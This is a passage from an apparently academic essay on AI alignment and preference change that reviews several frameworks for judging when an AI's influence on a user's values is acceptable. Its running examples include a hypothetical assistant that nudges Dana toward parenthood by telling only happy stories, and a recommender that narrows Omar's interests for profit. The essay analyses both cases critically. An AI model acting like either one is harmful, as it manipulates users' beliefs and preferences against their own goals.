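Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish preference change from permissible preference change and from manipulation. They define a preference broadly, as any conscious or unconscious mental process that makes someone like or dislike something, so habits and cravings count. In their framework, people's preferences depend on the surroundings in which they choose, their skills and their past behaviour. Clara's teacher mainly improves her skills, which can affect her preferences because people tend to like what they find easy. Omar's service changes his surroundings, and each video he watches affects what it offers him next.

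Besides higher-order preferences, Franklin and colleagues consider preference-change preferences, which are preferences about how one's preferences form. A smoker may want to lose her craving and still refuse hypnosis. If someone hypnotised her secretly, she would get the preferences she wanted by a route she had rejected. Franklin and colleagues cite Colburn's objection to covert influence and Sunstein's view that manipulation fails to engage people's capacity for reflective choice. They conclude that people have strong reason to want influences on them to be free of manipulation, to be in their interest and to help them pursue their own goals.

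Clara wanted to broaden her tastes through study, so her teacher passes. Omar never agreed to the narrowing, which served the company's interests and did nothing for his goals. Dana's assistant fails the part of the test about serving her goals, because she wanted to remain childless. Whether it acted in her interest depends on whether parenthood is better for her, and the test was supposed to let us avoid that question.

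People may also give permission because of the influence itself. After six months, Omar may say that he is happy to let the service choose for him, and Elsa may come to approve of the cult's methods. Counting only permission given beforehand would exclude these cases, but it would also disregard the later approval of someone who distrusted therapy until it helped her. Appealing to idealised preferences, usually those formed through calm reflection with full information, doesn't solve the problem. As Franklin and colleagues point out, choosing those conditions already reflects a view about how to form preferences, and some people feel that their true preferences emerge in emotional moments.

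People's preferences about how their own preferences change are most useful as instructions given in advance. Dana might tell her assistant to answer her questions about parenthood but not to talk her into having children. The assistant could follow that instruction without knowing whether she would be better off as a parent.

### Measuring influence against a baseline

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, try to put such limits into mathematical form. They represent a person's preferences in four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. The machine's actions, and the way its designers have it present options and ask questions, can alter these layers as well as her beliefs. The machine pursues its best estimate of her well-being over the whole course of events, subject to five constraints:

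- *Inner coherence*: conflict between the layers, added up over time, must stay below a threshold.
- *Reflective endorsement*: by her final preferences, she must not be too dissatisfied with what happened.
- *Bounded influence*: her preferences must stay close to those she would have had under a baseline policy.
- *Epistemic integrity*: the machine must not be expected to increase the factual errors that shape her preferences.
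- *Empowerment*: the less certain the machine is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

For bounded influence, let θₜ be her preferences at time *t*, π the machine's policy and π₀ the baseline. The gap at time *t* is

Δ(*t*) = *d*(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀]),

where *d* measures distance and E stands for an expected value. The gap may never exceed a limit δ, and the sum of the gaps over all periods may not exceed a budget *B*. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education.

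This choice can determine the outcome. Suppose an AI tutor might replace Clara's teacher, and we can measure how much Clara likes modern quartets on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Term | No lessons | Human teacher | AI tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Compared with no lessons, the AI tutor's gaps are 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which add up to 1.2. Compared with the human teacher, they are 0, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.1, which add up to 0.2. If δ is 0.2 and *B* is 0.5, the tutor exceeds both limits when compared with no lessons, but neither when compared with the human teacher.

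The formula's δ limits how far a preference can move from the baseline, although Kanwal and Tran present it as a limit on the speed of change. A slow change can therefore exceed it as surely as a fast one. A lasting change also counts against the budget again in every period. If Clara's liking stayed just 0.1 above the baseline, she would use up the budget of 0.5 in five terms, and no finite budget would permit a lifelong love of music over a long enough horizon. Because the formula uses averages, it can also miss influence. A recommender with an even chance of making Omar 0.4 keener on football or 0.4 less keen leaves his expected preference unchanged, although it is certain to change his actual preference.

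A designer could correct these faults by counting only new change and comparing whole distributions. Choosing the baseline is harder, as it was for the news feed that Carroll and colleagues describe. Kanwal and Tran say that the right baseline depends partly on cultural context, but if that context includes constant pressure from Dana's family to have children, a pushy assistant may look harmless. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where a person's existing path involves addiction, discrimination or violence. Such a baseline would protect Jayamma's acceptance of unequal pay.

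Reflective endorsement doesn't help much in judging Omar's or Dana's case, since both approve of the result. Epistemic integrity is more useful in Dana's. Suppose she correctly believes that 30 per cent of people like her find parenthood disappointing, and after a month of happy stories from her assistant she puts the figure at 10 per cent. Every story was true, but her estimate is now 20 percentage points too low. This is probably the best objection to the assistant, because it doesn't depend on whether she should become a parent. The assistant could meet it by also telling her about disappointed parents, in the right proportion. Empowerment is a further reason not to rush her, since waiting keeps both options open, though only for some years.

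Omar may have no false beliefs. If he still wants to be someone who knows history, his evenings of football conflict with that wish, and the requirement of inner coherence counts against the service. But the conflict also disappears if he stops caring about history, so the service could meet that requirement by wearing down his deeper preference. Kanwal and Tran cite some evidence that narrowing people's interests in this way does not benefit them. In one set of findings, recommender systems narrowed what people saw and chose without making them more satisfied. In a randomised study, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 US election became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being.

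### Why choices do not show what kind of change occurred

An assistant also has to recognise a real change of preference. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied how steady people's moral choices are by asking which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including dependent children, years on the waiting list, expected years of life gained and past violent crimes. Participants compared 60 pairs of patients in each of up to five sessions, over as long as two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the features and patients reordered each time so that people would not remember their answers. The analysis covers the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

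On average, people changed their answers to a repeated pair about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair, and did so more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. The assumption that Ines slips one time in ten falls within this range.

Keswani and colleagues then trained models to predict each participant's choices. They compared 153 people whose answers and apparent decision rules were both relatively unstable with 147 people for whom both were stable. Models trained on one person's choices had an error rate that was, on average, 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. For a language model trained on everyone's choices, the difference was 5 points. In three of four tests, the individual models for the unstable group also became less accurate the more questions participants had answered since the models were trained.

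Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, perhaps because they were tired or because they had worked out what mattered most to them. Suppose a participant, Ruth, weighs all eight features in her first session and only expected years of life in her last. She would give the same answers whether she was tired or had become convinced that only years of life should count, so a thousand more pairs would not distinguish the two explanations. But they call for different treatment. If she chose patient A the first six times she saw a pair and patient B the last four, an assistant that treats the variation as noise will count all ten answers equally and pick A, while one that treats it as the result of reflection will give her latest answers more weight and may pick B.

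Armstrong and Mindermann proved a general version of this point in 2018. As Franklin and colleagues report it, an observer must make some normative assumptions to infer both what a person prefers and how rational she is. Keswani and colleagues found that unsteady answers were associated with harder pairs, more complex decision rules and slower responses, so the changes were not purely random. But thinking hard can improve a judgement or merely make it less steady. Their participants were also laypeople making hypothetical choices over a short period, so the study is weak evidence about changes as large as Dana's.

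They conclude that machines need to know people's reasons as well as their choices. Reasons can mislead too, as when Jonas sincerely says he lost interest in flying because pilots are bus drivers in uniform. But a friend can at least question him about that reason, which nobody can do with a list of his choices.

### An adviser that asks for reasons

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, proposes a personal AI adviser that does this questioning. It keeps one model of the user as she is and another of the person she wants to become, and tries to help her become that person. Lang's example is a lapsed vegetarian who wants to become vegetarian again and asks whether to accept a meat dish from a generous host. When the adviser reminds her of her aim, she replies that she doesn't hold that value.

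When a person says she doesn't hold a value that her adviser attributes to her, the adviser may have misunderstood her, she may have changed, or she may still hold the value and be making excuses. "I never cared about that" suggests a misunderstanding and "I no longer do" suggests a change, but someone making excuses could say either. An adviser that insists on the old value may ignore a real change, while one that gives way at once may help her betray something she still cares about.

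Lang proposes co-reasoning, in which the user and the adviser both have to give reasons. It resembles the conversations Khader recommends. The adviser compares what the user says she values, what she aspires to and what she does, and asks her about the discrepancies. It expects a fuller explanation when a change is abrupt, large and poorly motivated. She has to give the adviser reason to believe that her values have changed, but she does not have to prove that eating meat is right. If it remains unclear whether they have, the adviser does not change its models until it learns more.

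Suddenness is an unreliable warning sign. Omar's tastes drifted over six months, so each step would have drawn little scrutiny, whereas a sudden change after the birth of a child is normal. The adviser should also ask whether its own advice caused the change. Otherwise, Dana's assistant could persuade her to want a child and then accept her reasons as proof that she had changed her mind on her own. Lang warns more generally that users may believe an adviser's claims about them until the claims come true. The proposed remedy is a cautious default style that users can change. Lang adds that advertisers, friends and families already influence us, but few of them are available all day with a detailed model of the person.

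This design drops the stability assumption, because both models can change, and the availability assumption, because the user may only half understand what she aspires to. It also drops independence, since an adviser without influence would be pointless. It keeps a version of the authority assumption, in that the adviser tells her what she would tell herself if she were more like the person she wants to be, and never what is good in itself. No theorem guarantees that she will be better off, but Lang's adviser can offer a procedure in which she makes the decisions and can demand reasons for any claim about her. Even that depends on whether its reasons match how it actually reached its conclusions, which is still hard to check in language models.

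A defender of preference-based assistance can reply that a Bayesian machine could do much of this, with a low prior probability serving as the burden of proof. If the adviser gives a sudden, large change a 5 per cent chance of being genuine, and the user's explanation is ten times as likely if it is, the probability rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.95), or about 34 per cent. For a minor change that started at 50 per cent, the same explanation would raise it to 91 per cent. This is a good reply about learning, but the machine must include hypotheses in which preferences change, so it too gives up the assumption that they are stable. It also treats the conversation as evidence about the user's preferences, although good conversations sometimes change them.

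### Standards for a role

Changing people's tastes is part of a music teacher's job but not an accountant's. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* builds on such differences, proposing that an AI system should meet standards suited to its role and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. A user's preferences then serve as information about how to help her. Some current training already works roughly like this, because raters typically judge whether a language model's answers are helpful or harmless, which may differ from what the raters would want for themselves.

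The proposed standard for a general-purpose assistant is the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits uncertainty about what a person values and is wary of applying her preferences from one part of life to another. When a choice is difficult because the options are hard to compare, it helps her understand them without taking a side. It lets her values develop through exploration and reflection without manipulating them, and it may refuse to help her harm others.

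By this standard, Dana's assistant is wrong to campaign for parenthood, even if a friend could reasonably do the same. Clara's teacher is doing his job. Omar's case is unclear because nobody has settled what a recommender's job is. It ought to show him a range of things if it should act like a librarian, but he has less to complain about if it is more like a sports channel.

The proposal drops the authority assumption, since it measures success by how well the assistant fills its role. The standard can apply to someone whose preferences change or who can't yet judge an option, so it doesn't need the other three assumptions either. For narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade one value against another, the paper accepts learned reward functions. The theorems about assistance games can still apply there when their premises hold. Others could check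 a general-purpose assistant's conduct against a known standard, as people expect with a doctor or a lawyer, though this would not guarantee the client a good result.

Defenders of preferences can answer that people have preferences about how others treat them. Dana's utility function could include a strong wish not to be steered, and an assistant serving it would not steer her. This works while she has the wish, but if the assistant first persuades her that steering is fine, her new utility function permits steering that the role's standard still forbids.

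A more serious objection is that a rule against manipulation requires a way to recognise it, and the paper refers readers to Ammann on which value changes are acceptable. The people who negotiate standards may themselves have adapted to their circumstances. For example, the workers at Jayamma's kiln might agree that an assistant should not bring up women's pay. The paper favours principles that people could justify to one another, which would give Jayamma grounds to object, but someone would still have to think of objecting.

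### Values with their reasons attached

Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that machines should represent more than preference rankings. A ranking can record that someone puts her career before her friends, but not whether she does so out of ambition or because of pressure from others. They also argue that a ranking does not specify what counts as full information, so attempts to repair preferences by idealising them take their standards from elsewhere. Written principles have a similar weakness, since an instruction to be helpful does not settle what to do when a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam.

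They instead propose "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value without dictating which values people should hold. In one version, a value is a criterion that someone uses in choosing and does not treat merely as a means to something else. An assistant built this way would ask Omar what he gets from football. He might name friendship with other fans, or he might find that he watches only because the next video starts automatically.

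Such models can also treat some changes as improvements from the person's own point of view. A new value may correct an error or omission in an old one, or provide a way to decide between two values when they conflict. Someone torn between honesty and tact might come to care about respect for the listener, and use that to decide when to be frank. Clara's change fits this pattern because she now hears things in the music that she used to miss. Omar's does not, because he lost interest in history without finding anything wrong with it. Dana may feel that she had overlooked something important about parenthood, but a person who stays childless may come to feel the same about independence.

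Edelman and colleagues describe Moral Graph Elicitation, a trial of this approach by Klingefjord and colleagues. A language model interviewed people about questions such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some who first wanted ChatGPT to cite the Bible against abortion decided on reflection that she should have a chance to talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one value to another in that situation would become wiser, and the researchers combined these judgements into a graph. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent thought the process and its result fair, even if their own value did not win.

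That is impressive agreement on a divisive subject, but it shows that people accept the procedure, not that the winning values are wiser. On parenthood, the graph might contain a cycle, because parents could say that moving from independence to devotion makes a person wiser, while contented childless people could say the reverse.

*Full-Stack Alignment* also covers the institutions around AI systems. Omar's recommender may do exactly what the company that owns it wants, because the company earns more when he watches longer. Edelman and colleagues suggest intermediaries that would bargain for large groups of users and pay each service according to how much it helps those users flourish by their own values. This would weaken the company's incentive to narrow what Omar sees. But if the payment depended on how satisfied he said he was, the service could still profit by making him easier to satisfy.

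This approach drops the authority assumption for bare preferences. It also drops the stability assumption, because it expects values to develop, and the independence assumption, because reflective interviews can change the values they are meant to record. It offers transparency instead of a theorem, since people could inspect the value behind an action and dispute it. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the work is still mostly theoretical, and their open questions include how to tell real moral help from subtle manipulation.

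A defender of preferences can object that a theory of what counts as a value shifts judgement from users to designers. Barnes saw the same danger in outsiders' views of disability. Omar may simply like football and need no better reason. The defender can add that some utility function will still represent the assistant's choices if they are consistent enough, but this would not show that the assistant had correctly weighed Omar's old interests against his new one.
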